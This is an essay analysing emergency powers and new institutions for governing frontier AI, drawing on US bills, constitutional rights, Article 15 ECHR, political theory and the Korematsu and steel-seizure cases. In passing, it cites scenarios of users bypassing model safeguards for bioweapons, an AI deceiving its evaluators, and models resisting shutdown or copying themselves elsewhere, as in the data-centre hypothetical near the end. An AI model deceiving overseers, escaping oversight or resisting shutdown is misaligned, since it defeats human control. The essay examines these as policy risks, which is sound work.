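# Emergency powers and new institutions for governing advanced AI: what they cost in liberty and property, and when that cost is justified

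## What emergency powers are, and which rights they meet

Emergency powers let a government act faster or further than ordinary law allows, on the ground that an emergency exists. Governments have used them in wars, strikes and epidemics, and some officials and lawmakers now want them for artificial intelligence (AI). If officials come to believe that a company's AI model may cause a catastrophe, may they switch it off, take it over, or forbid the company to build its successor? And who decides whether that belief is well-founded enough to act on?

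The United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI, as lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore explained in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Officials who want to act quickly must therefore rely on statutes Congress wrote for other crises or ask for new ones. One of several bills that would supply them is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

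### The models and the dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use proxies. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a stricter bill of September 2026, relies on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Its House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations in training, as reported in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Unlike a revenue test, a compute test can cover a dangerous model that its developer has not yet sold, but it also covers models of the same size that may be harmless.

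A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An order to switch a model off therefore works only on the copies the government can reach. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US government's readiness for AI crises, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that a leak or theft of weights could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond.

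Defenders of strong powers cite two dangers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) also treats separately. The first is deliberate misuse. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario for this danger, a company hands much of its research to an AI system. Progress speeds up roughly tenfold, and the evaluators admit that they probably could not tell if the system were lying to them.

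Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, as cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their wording. That definition may be sensible for research, but it would make a poor legal trigger, because emergency powers would become available only when they could no longer do much.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the second danger. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers can increasingly study it through measurable precursors, such as whether a system resists shutdown or can copy itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns, however, that regulators who overestimate the risk may neglect harms that are nearer and easier to measure. Barnett (2026)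 argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should act early, because they may lose the ability to restrain AI at all as hardware spreads and algorithms improve, and may not notice when this happens. His argument has some force, but governments that follow it would take powers before they have the evidence that would normally justify them.

### Emergency powers, standing powers and new institutions

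A standing power is authority that ordinary law gives permanently to a public body, which can use it without declaring an emergency. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act at any time against a company that deceives consumers. A new institution is a body that may hold standing or emergency powers.

An emergency power is not necessarily harsher than a standing one. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of very large models disclose how they trained and tested them (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). Disclosure is a modest burden, but The Hill's opinion article *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent* attacked the order largely over the source of its authority, calling it an abuse of a war-powers law and complaining that Congress had no part in it. A standing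 licensing law, by contrast, could keep a model off the market permanently without any emergency.

Lawyers disagree about how far the old statutes apply to AI. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from a legal research institute, lists the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the promising tools, but concludes that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. A writer for Lawfare, a legal publication, considered only whether the president could order companies to submit models for vetting, and thought the economic powers act was easy to dismiss as a basis for such an order. Both may be right, because a statute can cover some dealings in AI without giving the government authority to inspect a model before release.

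One measure can combine a new institution, standing powers and emergency powers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced and which remains in committee, would create a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a standing power to approve advanced models before deployment. The department could also order potentially dangerous systems off the internet or have them "rendered inoperative", according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This last power functions as an emergency power because it rests on a claim of danger and permits drastic action, although the statute would grant it permanently. The AI Kill Switch Act would create no new institution. It would give the existing Department of Homeland Security a standing power to make companies ensure their systems can be stopped,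 and an emergency power to order them stopped.

### Four rights

The first right at issue is property, because a model is an expensive asset. The US Constitution requires compensation for a taking, which is a government seizure of private property or a regulation severe enough to count as one. If a company spends several hundred million dollars on a model and a regulator then forbids its release, the company still owns the weights but can earn nothing from them. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis that favours restrictions on dangerous models, Mark and Scher (2025) concede that the government may owe compensation for such an investment, but they do not examine the question further.

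The threat to speech comes from prior restraint, a government ban or licence requirement that applies before publication. To uphold an outright ban on publication, American courts require proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. A licensing scheme can survive more easily if it has clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. These protections may apply to some parts of an AI model but not others. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not weights, which only machines read. They also note the counterargument that a language model's function is to produce expression, so function and expression cannot be separated. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

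A case from 2026 shows why the form of a restraint matters. In July Axios reported that the Trump administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of its GPT-5.6 model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, interpreted this as formalising a practice of government approval before release. But The Standard noted that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed in June, rules out mandatory licensing. If the think tank's reading is correct, companies face something like a licence without the published criteria, deadlines or way to challenge decisions in court that a lawful licensing scheme would need.

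The right to privacy limits how the state may search and monitor people, and in the United States the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Emergency proposals for AI tend to need some monitoring, since officials cannot respond to a danger inside a company unless they know about it. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with employees, and auditors who work inside the companies with privileged access to security-relevant information, as resident inspectors do in nuclear safety. The company would give up some secrecy. Depending on what the auditors may open, they could also read staff messages or customers' conversations with the model, even though those people had no say in the arrangement.

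Due process requires the government to act fairly when it deprives someone of life, liberty or property, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the state. Mark and Scher consider a regulator that wants to withdraw an AI model's licence. Their closest precedent is *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured motorist's licence after an accident without first giving him a hearing on whether he might be liable. An AI company could likewise ask for a hearing before losing its licence. But courts also let officials act first when the public is in imminent danger, as in a 1908 case about diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect this exception to cover a dangerous model. The analogy seems weaker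 than they allow, because an inspector can usually establish that food has gone bad, while an AI company may dispute whether its model is dangerous.

### Proportionality and Article 15

None of these four rights is absolute. A common test of how far a government may go is proportionality, which requires a measure to suit its aim, go no further than needed and do less harm than it prevents. An order to shut down a model that criminals have begun using to plan attacks would suit its aim if the developer held the only copy of the weights, but would hardly do so if copies were already in circulation. It would go too far if a slowdown, or a block on certain requests, would have been enough. Comparing the harms is the hardest step, because officials must weigh a fairly certain loss, to the company and to everyone who relies on the model, against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can state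 with confidence. A large enough catastrophe will outweigh almost any loss, even at a tiny probability, so the test constrains officials only if somebody makes them defend the probability as well.

American courts apply related tests, but how strict the test is depends on the right at stake. A law that restricts speech for its content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. The same shutdown order could therefore fail if a court treated it as a restriction on speech and easily pass if the court treated it as a regulation of business.

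Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to suspend, or "derogate from", some of its obligations under the treaty in an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists three conditions: there must be a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", the measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they must be consistent with the state's other duties under international law. The state must also inform the Secretary General of the Council of Europe of what it has done and why. It may never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and punishment without law, or the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. The rights to property, expression, privacy and a fair hearing are not on that list.

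The Court sets a high threshold. There must be an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, and ordinary restrictions must be plainly inadequate to meet it. The danger must be actual or imminent, although in a case about British measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Court held that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. A government worried about AI would surely rely on that ruling. It would still struggle to justify a derogation over a model that had not yet hurt anyone, because according to the guide, the emergencies the Court has accepted involved terrorism and an attempted coup. A dispute over one company's model might not reach Article 15 at all, since the Court first asks whether the Convention's ordinary provisions can justify the measure and considers the derogation only if they cannot.

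Judges in Strasbourg give national governments wide latitude, reasoning that those governments are closer to events, but the latitude has limits. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined such complaints, rejected the Greek military regime's claim that it faced an emergency. In the British case, the Court accepted that the emergency was real but found the measures disproportionate because they discriminated against foreign nationals, as EachOther, a British human rights site, explains. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the Court was ready to accept a simplified procedure for dismissing public employees after the 2016 coup attempt, but it faulted the Turkish courts for not properly examining the arguments of a man dismissed under it.

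Limits on how long emergency powers last are weak. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as "temporary", but the Court's guide to Article 15 notes that the case law has never explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary. The emergency in Northern Ireland went on for many years. Powers can also be used for purposes other than the original one. One of the newer cases on the Court's *Article 15* page concerns home curfews in France. Parliament had passed the emergency legislation after terrorist attacks, and the authorities used it against people they suspected of violence around a climate summit.

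### Five questions

Two laws may both bear the name of emergency power and treat these rights quite differently. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. What triggers the power? It may be an event, such as an incident that a company has to report, or a forecast, such as an official's finding that a model could help someone build a weapon. A forecast permits earlier action and gives a court less to check.
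2. Who decides? Constitutional lawyers often want the body that declares an emergency to be separate from the body that gains power by it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act the Department of Homeland Security would both judge the danger and issue the order, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
3. How long does it last? A sunset clause makes a power or a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Even a short order can do lasting damage in this industry, where a model that returns after some months may find that its customers have gone elsewhere.
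4. Who reviews it? A court or a legislature may do so, before the order takes effect or afterwards. Much depends on whether the reviewers can see the evidence, which may consist of classified intelligence or the company's own test results.
5. Who bears the loss? It may fall on the company and its investors, on customers who built their work around the model, or on taxpayers if the state pays compensation. If officials hold back and the danger proves real, it falls on the public.

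## Theories of when emergency power is justified

Political writers have long disagreed about who may declare an emergency and how far the law binds those who govern during one. The oldest arrangement they commonly argue over is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic, a lawful office with fixed limits.

### Dictatorship under rules

In a crisis, the Roman Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief magistrates elected each year, appoint a dictator. The appointing consul could not choose himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator was given a stated task, usually to fight a war or put down a rising, and served for at most six months, without renewal. He held the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about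 ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom overstayed his term.

The Roman rules held partly because a small aristocracy rotated through high office and each family wanted the others to step down on time. In 82 BC Sulla, whose army had just taken the city, revived the dictatorship without a time limit, and Caesar later held it for life. Ackerman gives another reason to doubt that the office would suit a modern state. Voters pick seasoned politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to push out a Churchill just when the war was going badly. Both points are compatible with keeping the central Roman rule that nobody should declare an emergency that enlarges his own power.

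Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, built on that rule in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He had studied Rome, Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that democracies in grave danger do concentrate power, so the useful question is how they can do it safely. He gave eleven criteria. The most important come to this:

- Nobody should start such a regime unless it is necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
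- The people who will hold the power should decide neither when it begins nor when it ends.
- The government should provide for the ending at the outset.
- No measure should go further than the crisis requires, or be permanent in character or effect.
- Those who used the power should answer for what they did, and the country should return as fully as it can to its former condition.

Weimar Germany shows that written criteria like these may achieve little. Its constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency and let parliament annul the decrees. When parliament did so in 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decree again. A defender of Rossiter could rightly reply that he offered standards for citizens to judge a government by, and that no text protects a constitution whose officials want to be rid of it. But this doesn't explain how to give somebody both the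 power and the motive to enforce the standards. Ackerman, who tries to do this in his own design, remarks that a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch the wording of a limit.

### Power outside the law

John Locke thought no set of rules could be enough. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he described prerogative as the executive's power to act at its own discretion for the public good, without the authority of law and sometimes against it. He argued that this power is needed because legislatures are slow, are not always in session, and cannot foresee everything. A law may also do harm if applied strictly, as when it forbids people to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Only the public good justifies the use of prerogative, so a ruler who uses it for his own ends has no right to it.

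Locke admitted that no judge on earth could settle whether a ruler had used prerogative well. If the abuse was bad enough, the people might "appeal to heaven", meaning resist. Revolution is a poor remedy for most abuses because it does more harm than they do. Locke also saw that good princes were in one way the most dangerous to liberty, because people let them exceed the law and worse successors then claimed the same freedom as a right. He answered that the people may narrow prerogative by statute whenever they like, and that doing so takes nothing from the ruler that belonged to him. But a legislature that does this is responding to the last abuse, and its statute may not fit the next emergency.

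Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, drew a harsher conclusion from the same difficulty. *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". Schmitt argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and that no rule can specify in advance what will count as an extreme emergency or what it will take to end one. He concluded that somebody must decide both, and that a constitution can at most name that person, who stands above the law in an emergency. Unlike Locke's executive, Schmitt's sovereign does not answer to a public good that exists apart from his own will.

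Schmitt concludes too quickly that because law cannot foresee the danger, it cannot limit the response. A constitution can leave "emergency" vague and still settle who votes on it, how soon they must vote, and when the power lapses. Jens Elo Petersen Rytter, a Danish law professor writing in the Nordic Journal of European Law (2025), observes that where parliament, government and courts each hold separate powers, none can claim to be the sovereign.

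A follower of Schmitt would reply that in a real crisis one of the institutions sharing power prevails anyway, and that the sharing only hides which one. Some constitutions come close to what he described. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president decides whether a threat is grave enough and how long the emergency lasts. De Gaulle used it in 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria and kept it in force for months after the revolt had collapsed. But France chose this arrangement, and Germany, after the experience of Weimar, chose instead to require parliament's approval for an emergency and to protect most basic rights while it lasts.

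### Ackerman's emergency constitution

Ackerman, a Yale law professor, wrote about a different danger, terrorism, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that terrorists may kill thousands but are in no position to replace the government, so the old case for unlimited power, that the state might otherwise perish, does not apply. After an attack, he says, the government owes people "reassurance", by which he means visible and effective action to prevent a second one. The main power he would grant is to detain suspects on evidence too weak for an ordinary arrest. He is less worried that the state will be too weak in the weeks after an attack than that each attack will add more permanent restrictions.

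His scheme works in steps.

1. An attack kills many people and threatens more. A warning of an attack is not enough, because security services always have warnings and outsiders cannot check secret ones.
2. The executive declares an emergency and acts alone, for a week if the legislature is sitting and for two weeks at most if it is not.
3. The legislature may continue the emergency by simple majority for two or three months.
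4. Each further two months needs a larger majority: 60 per cent, then 70, then 80 every time after that.
5. Before each vote, oversight committees on which the opposition has most of the seats report to the legislature. They have immediate access to all government documents.
6. When the emergency ends, an inquiry under an opposition chair reports on it within a year.

Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and the executive declares an emergency on 1 March, the day of an attack. The legislature votes as follows. The first and last counts are Ackerman's examples, and the middle two are invented.

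| Date | Vote | Needed | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Approval | 51 | 99–1 | Runs to 8 May |
| 8 May | First renewal | 60 | 88–12 | Runs to 8 July |
| 8 July | Second renewal | 70 | 76–24 | Runs to 8 September |
| 8 September | Third renewal | 80 | 79–21 | Lapses |

The emergency ends although almost four-fifths of the members want to keep it, because blocking the third renewal takes only 21 votes, compared with 41 for the first. The government cannot avoid this by declaring a new emergency the next day with a bare majority, because the threshold falls as slowly as it rose, starting at 80 per cent, dropping to 70 after two months, and so on.

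Several reasons support the rising scale. Detention for six months harms a person far more than detention for a week, and a legislature that keeps approving renewals grows used to doing so. An executive that knows it will soon need opposition votes has reason to act with restraint from the start. And a member who voted for the first renewals can vote against a later one without looking soft on terrorism. South Africa has a two-step version, in which later extensions need 60 per cent of the National Assembly. Ackerman thinks 60 per cent is too low for a country where one party had won 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency alone.

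Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that Ackerman's scheme would give a government the powers it needs. Much of the work that prevents attacks is dull, such as collating information, and requires narrow powers that are always available, whereas Ackerman offers sweeping ones for a few months. They also thought politicians would find it hard not to declare an emergency. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few of them would want to tell the victims' families that this was no emergency. Even if an attack came only every five years and led to six months of emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under special rules. Their deepest objection was that constitutional law improves when people remember the wrongs that judges once excused, and a regime outside it would encourage people to forget them.

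Ackerman answers some of this by arguing that early round-ups may catch a few of the real conspirators and disrupt a second attack, and that a president who declares an emergency without good cause will face a vote within days. The vote is an effective check on a declaration that nobody believes in. It is much weaker in the shopping-mall case, where the legislators who are supposed to rebuke the president are afraid to do so.

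Emergency measures can also outlast an emergency by becoming ordinary law. After the Paris attacks of 2015, France's president declared an emergency for 12 days, but it lasted until 2017. As it was about to expire, parliament wrote several of its measures into permanent law (Johnson 2026, *Permanent Emergency*). Requiring a larger majority for each extension would probably have ended the emergency sooner, but it could not have stopped parliament from passing those laws, which needed only an ordinary majority.

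### Deference and three answers to it

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think this protection of liberty is largely misplaced. They start from a trade-off between security and liberty. Some policies are plainly bad, such as a watch list so careless that it gets people detained merely for sharing a suspect's name, and correcting them improves both security and liberty. The best policies lie along a frontier, where more of one means less of the other. In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that an emergency calls for a new point on that frontier, that the executive is best placed to find it by weighing costs and benefits, and that judges should not second-guess the result.

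Much of their work disputes the usual reasons for stricter review. *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) disputed the claims that emergency powers work like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and never quite shrinking back, and that frightened people support foolish measures. *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* argued that majorities are no more likely to mistreat outsiders in an emergency than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct such mistreatment during one. Vermeule (2008) added that executives usually gain authority in a crisis, so critics must show that they gain more than rational legislators would give them. That is a fair demand, though it is equally hard to show that they gain no more. Huq (2007), in *Foolish Deference*, objected that the Bush administration's claims to competence conflicted with mounting evidence of negligence, including missing stacks of cash.

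David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher in Toronto, holds that government must act under law throughout an emergency. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he describes two ways it can fail to do so: a "legal black hole", where officials act without any legal control, and a "grey hole", where the controls are so weak that officials can do much as they please. He thinks the grey hole is worse because it gives unchecked power the appearance of legality. Posner and Vermeule's light review would be a clear case of a grey hole.

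One difficulty is that judges lack the secret information and the nerve to do better. Dyzenhaus replies that legislatures can design bodies that have the information, and points to a British tribunal where security-cleared advocates test secret evidence on behalf of people the government wants to deport. Such bodies take time to build, so his answer helps most where a legislature has prepared before the crisis.

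Oren Gross fears that judges who must find every necessary act lawful will bend the law until it permits too much. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes a version of Locke's prerogative that adds a public decision after the fact. An official who believes that only an illegal act will avert a disaster may commit it, but must openly acknowledge it. The public then decides whether to ratify it, for instance through an act of indemnity or a pardon, or to let the official face the consequences, and the law stays the same either way.

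Ackerman objects that people are in a panic at this moment, and that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness may feed the panic to stay in power. Gross answers that no official can be sure of forgiveness, which should make them hesitate. That seems right for an official acting alone but rather doubtful for a popular president. For example, Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, in 1861. Congress did not authorise the suspension until 1863, and detentions continued in the meantime.

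Jeremy Waldron's *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) criticizes the idea of a trade-off between liberty and security. It points out that when people speak of giving up some liberty for more security, the liberty is often somebody else's. If the police may detain members of one minority without charge, most citizens lose nothing and may feel safer. Adding up total liberty and total security hides this, and whether some people may be made to give up liberty for the safety of others is a question of justice. Waldron also notes that wider state powers themselves endanger people's security, and that a measure may be popular as a symbol without protecting anyone.

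Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replied that none of the many critiques of the trade-off thesis undermines it, and that some merely redefine liberty as a part of security or the reverse. He is right that security and liberty can trade off regardless of who bears the loss. But a government deciding how much liberty to give up for security still has to consider who bears the loss, and a court that defers to the government will not require it to do so.

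### *Korematsu* as a test

American courts deferred to the government on a large scale during the Second World War. In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas, and the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, refused to leave, and a federal court convicted him. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six to three. Justice Hugo Black, a noted civil libertarian, wrote that courts must view racial restrictions with suspicion, but he accepted the army's judgment that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal.

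On the same day, the Court held in another case that the government could not keep detaining citizens it conceded were loyal. By then, according to Tribe and Gudridge, some 61,000 citizens were in the camps, and most had been there for about two years.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He reasoned that a military order ends with the emergency, but a judgment approving it leaves a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official who can plausibly claim an urgent need. He wanted courts to withhold their approval but did not suggest that they should have stopped the army, a position close to Gross's.

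The government took decades to repudiate the internment. President Ford rescinded Roosevelt's order in 1976. In 1983 a federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the army's account of the danger. Congress apologised in 1988 and gave each surviving detainee $20,000, which Ackerman estimates at $3.36 a day in 1945 money for someone held for two years. The Supreme Court had not disowned the decision when Ackerman wrote in 2004, but it did so in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), where Chief Justice Roberts called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Yet in the same opinion the Court deferred to the president's security judgment and upheld his ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of repeating *Korematsu*'s reasoning.

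This history partly supports Posner and Vermeule. The camps closed and civil liberties grew in the decades after the war, contrary to the ratchet theory. But the recovery took more than forty years, and Ackerman argues that a society can tolerate such a slow correction only if emergencies are rare. A more direct problem for deference is that judges knew less than the executive in 1944 partly because the executive kept evidence from them. The exclusion also seems to have taken away a great deal of liberty for little or no security, so it was probably far from the frontier between security and liberty, and judges who defer have no way to discover this.

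The case is also a problem for Gross's theory. If officials in 1942 had admitted to breaking the law and asked the public to forgive them, it very likely would have, because most voters were not the ones who had to leave. Waldron's point about whose liberty is lost applies here.

Rytter offers a middle course that would have changed the result. He accepts that in an emergency the stakes are high, time is short, and the government has both the first responsibility and the better information. He therefore thinks courts should be cautious about second-guessing the government on questions of fact, such as how serious the threat is. They should be less cautious about discrimination and proportionality, which are ordinary judicial questions, and about fair procedure. Whoever asks for deference must argue for it. For example, when the European Court of Human Rights reviewed a Danish law passed after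 the refugee arrivals of 2015, it accepted that a crisis could justify making some refugees wait before applying to bring in their families, but not making them wait three years.

A court that followed this rule in 1944 could have accepted the army's fear of invasion and still asked why race decided who had to leave and why nobody got a hearing. But it would not have uncovered the missing intelligence reports, so deferring to the government on facts is still risky when the government controls the evidence.

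### Property as a constraint and as an institution

The people removed in 1942 also lost farms, shops and houses, which many sold within days for whatever they could get. American law is oddly uneven in how it compensates people for lost property and lost liberty. Ackerman points out that the owner of land taken for a highway has a constitutional right to its market price, while a person who spends years in prison for someone else's crime has no constitutional right to compensation. Whether property deserves such firm protection in an emergency depends on what one thinks property is.

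Locke thought that property existed before government. Each person owns his labour and comes to own unowned things by working on them, provided he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. People set up governments to protect what they already have, so a government may not take it without their consent, by which Locke meant the consent of a majority, given through its representatives. He thought this held even in an army, where a general may send a soldier to almost certain death and hang him for deserting, but may not take any of his money.

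In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick turned this tradition into a theory of rights as constraints. He held that a right limits what anyone may do to a person, and is not one more good to add to the total. On this view, a government may not seize a factory merely because the public would gain more than the owner would lose.

Taken literally, that would forbid people to pull down a house in the path of a fire, which Locke allowed. Nozick left open whether such constraints may be violated to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". Joel Feinberg offers a better answer with his example of a backpacker caught in a blizzard, who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The backpacker does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the furniture. On this view, people may take property in an emergency but must still compensate the owner. American courts have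 not always required compensation. In 1941 the army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the Japanese, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the government to pay the companies for them.

David Hume regarded property as a convention that people keep up because it is useful. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he observed that nobody respects it in a shipwreck, and that in a famine the authorities rightly open granaries without asking the owners. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that since law creates property, nobody can claim a natural holding that predates taxes and regulation. In their view, the public may revise the rules and should judge them by whether the whole system is just.

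Jeremy Bentham believed that law creates property, but his reasoning still gives an owner whom the public dislikes grounds to object when the government takes it. Property is useful because people can rely on it when they plan, and a government that takes things without warning destroys that reliance for everybody. Changes to property rules should therefore be general and announced in advance, and where the state must single out one owner, it should compensate them. The Supreme Court similarly explained in 1960 that the Constitution's compensation rule keeps the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should carry.

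Both theories usually support compensating an innocent owner who loses something for the general good. They disagree about owners whose property is the source of the danger. Someone who thinks of property as an institution can say that the public never had reason to grant a right to profit from such a thing, and may withdraw the right when it learns of the risk. A Lockean will agree that nobody has a right to endanger his neighbours, but will want the government to prove the danger before it takes anything.

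## The seizure of the American steel mills, 1952

In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the American steel industry to stop a strike during the Korean War, and in June the Supreme Court made him give it back. The decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), remains the leading American authority on whether a president may take private property in an emergency when no statute allows it. The steel companies offered no evidence against Truman's claim that a stoppage would endanger the country, arguing instead that the decision to seize the mills belonged to Congress.

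### What Truman took

The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire on 31 December 1951. When mediation failed, Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that helped control wartime inflation, and the union put off its strike. In March the Board recommended terms, which the union accepted and the companies refused. The union then called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

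Truman signed the seizure order a few hours before the deadline. In a broadcast that night, he said he would be failing his oath if he did not supply the troops in Korea with weapons and ammunition (Truman Library, 1952). He also called both sides to Washington for more talks. The government had its own stake in the dispute. Truman told Congress the next morning that the only other way he knew to keep the mills open was to let the companies raise their prices steeply, which he thought would wreck his controls on inflation.

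An outsider would have noticed little change after the seizure. Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, directed the president of each company to run it on the government's behalf. Managers stayed in their posts, and the companies still collected and spent money in their own names and could pay dividends. But Sawyer could overrule any of this, and he could set pay and working conditions, which the companies and the union had been arguing about for months. The order had no end date, and Sawyer was to return the mills when he judged that national defence no longer required him to hold them.

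### Why he lost

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court decided the case on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. The government had argued that the judges need not intervene so early, because the owners could claim money later. Justice Hugo Black answered that earlier cases made it doubtful whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking, and that the damage to a working business would be hard to measure.

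Black, who had written the *Korematsu* opinion eight years before, held for a six-to-three majority that a president's power must come from a statute or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure, and Black found no authority for it in the Constitution. He held that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take property at home to settle a labour dispute, and that his duty to carry out the laws did not allow him to make them. Congress could have authorised the seizure, but Truman could not order it on his own authority.

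It hurt Truman's case that Congress had given him other tools:

- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days, after which he had to report to Congress.
- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him order steel for the armed forces and seize any plant that failed to deliver it.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 let him acquire property through condemnation, the ordinary legal procedure for compulsory purchase.

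Truman had reasons for not using each of these laws. He had vetoed Taft-Hartley, and using it would have meant a court order against a strike that workers had already put off for 99 days. The government called condemnation too slow. Its excuse for not using the Selective Service Act was the weakest. Justice Tom Clark noted that the government had never explained why it could not use that law, and that officials with a similar power in 1918 had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania factory and seized it the same day.

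Congress had also considered and rejected a general power of seizure. During the debates on Taft-Hartley, the House voted by more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the president seize a struck industry to protect public health and security. Senator Robert Taft argued that if seizure were routinely available, whichever side expected to do better under it would stop bargaining seriously. He preferred that Congress pass a special law if a crisis came. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 statutes since 1916 in which Congress had allowed seizures, always limiting when they could happen or how long they could last.

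The ruling is narrower than Black's opinion makes it look. Clark believed that a president has extensive power in a grave emergency unless Congress has set a procedure for dealing with it, and he voted against Truman only because Congress had set one. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do under attack or the threat of one. Frankfurter did not decide whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it, which is close to the first stage of Ackerman's scheme. A president who ordered such a seizure in an emergency that Congress had never addressed might well win a majority of the Court.

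### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, joined the majority and wrote a separate opinion, which lawyers now cite more than any other from the case. He reasoned that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. To see how his test works, suppose a president orders the Secretary of Commerce to seize a data centre in Ohio because officials believe that an AI model running there is trying to copy itself to machines elsewhere. The company says the officials have misread its logs.

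1. Congress has passed a law allowing the president to seize a data centre for 30 days on a written finding of imminent danger. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can lend him. A court will presume that the order is valid, and the company will probably have to show that the federal government as a whole may not do this, or that officials ignored the terms of the law.
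2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the president and Congress may both have authority. He expected the result to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory, so the company's chances would be better if the danger looked remote.
3. Congress has required officials to get a court order before they disconnect a data centre, and the president has skipped that step. His power is now at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter in his hands alone, beyond the control of Congress.

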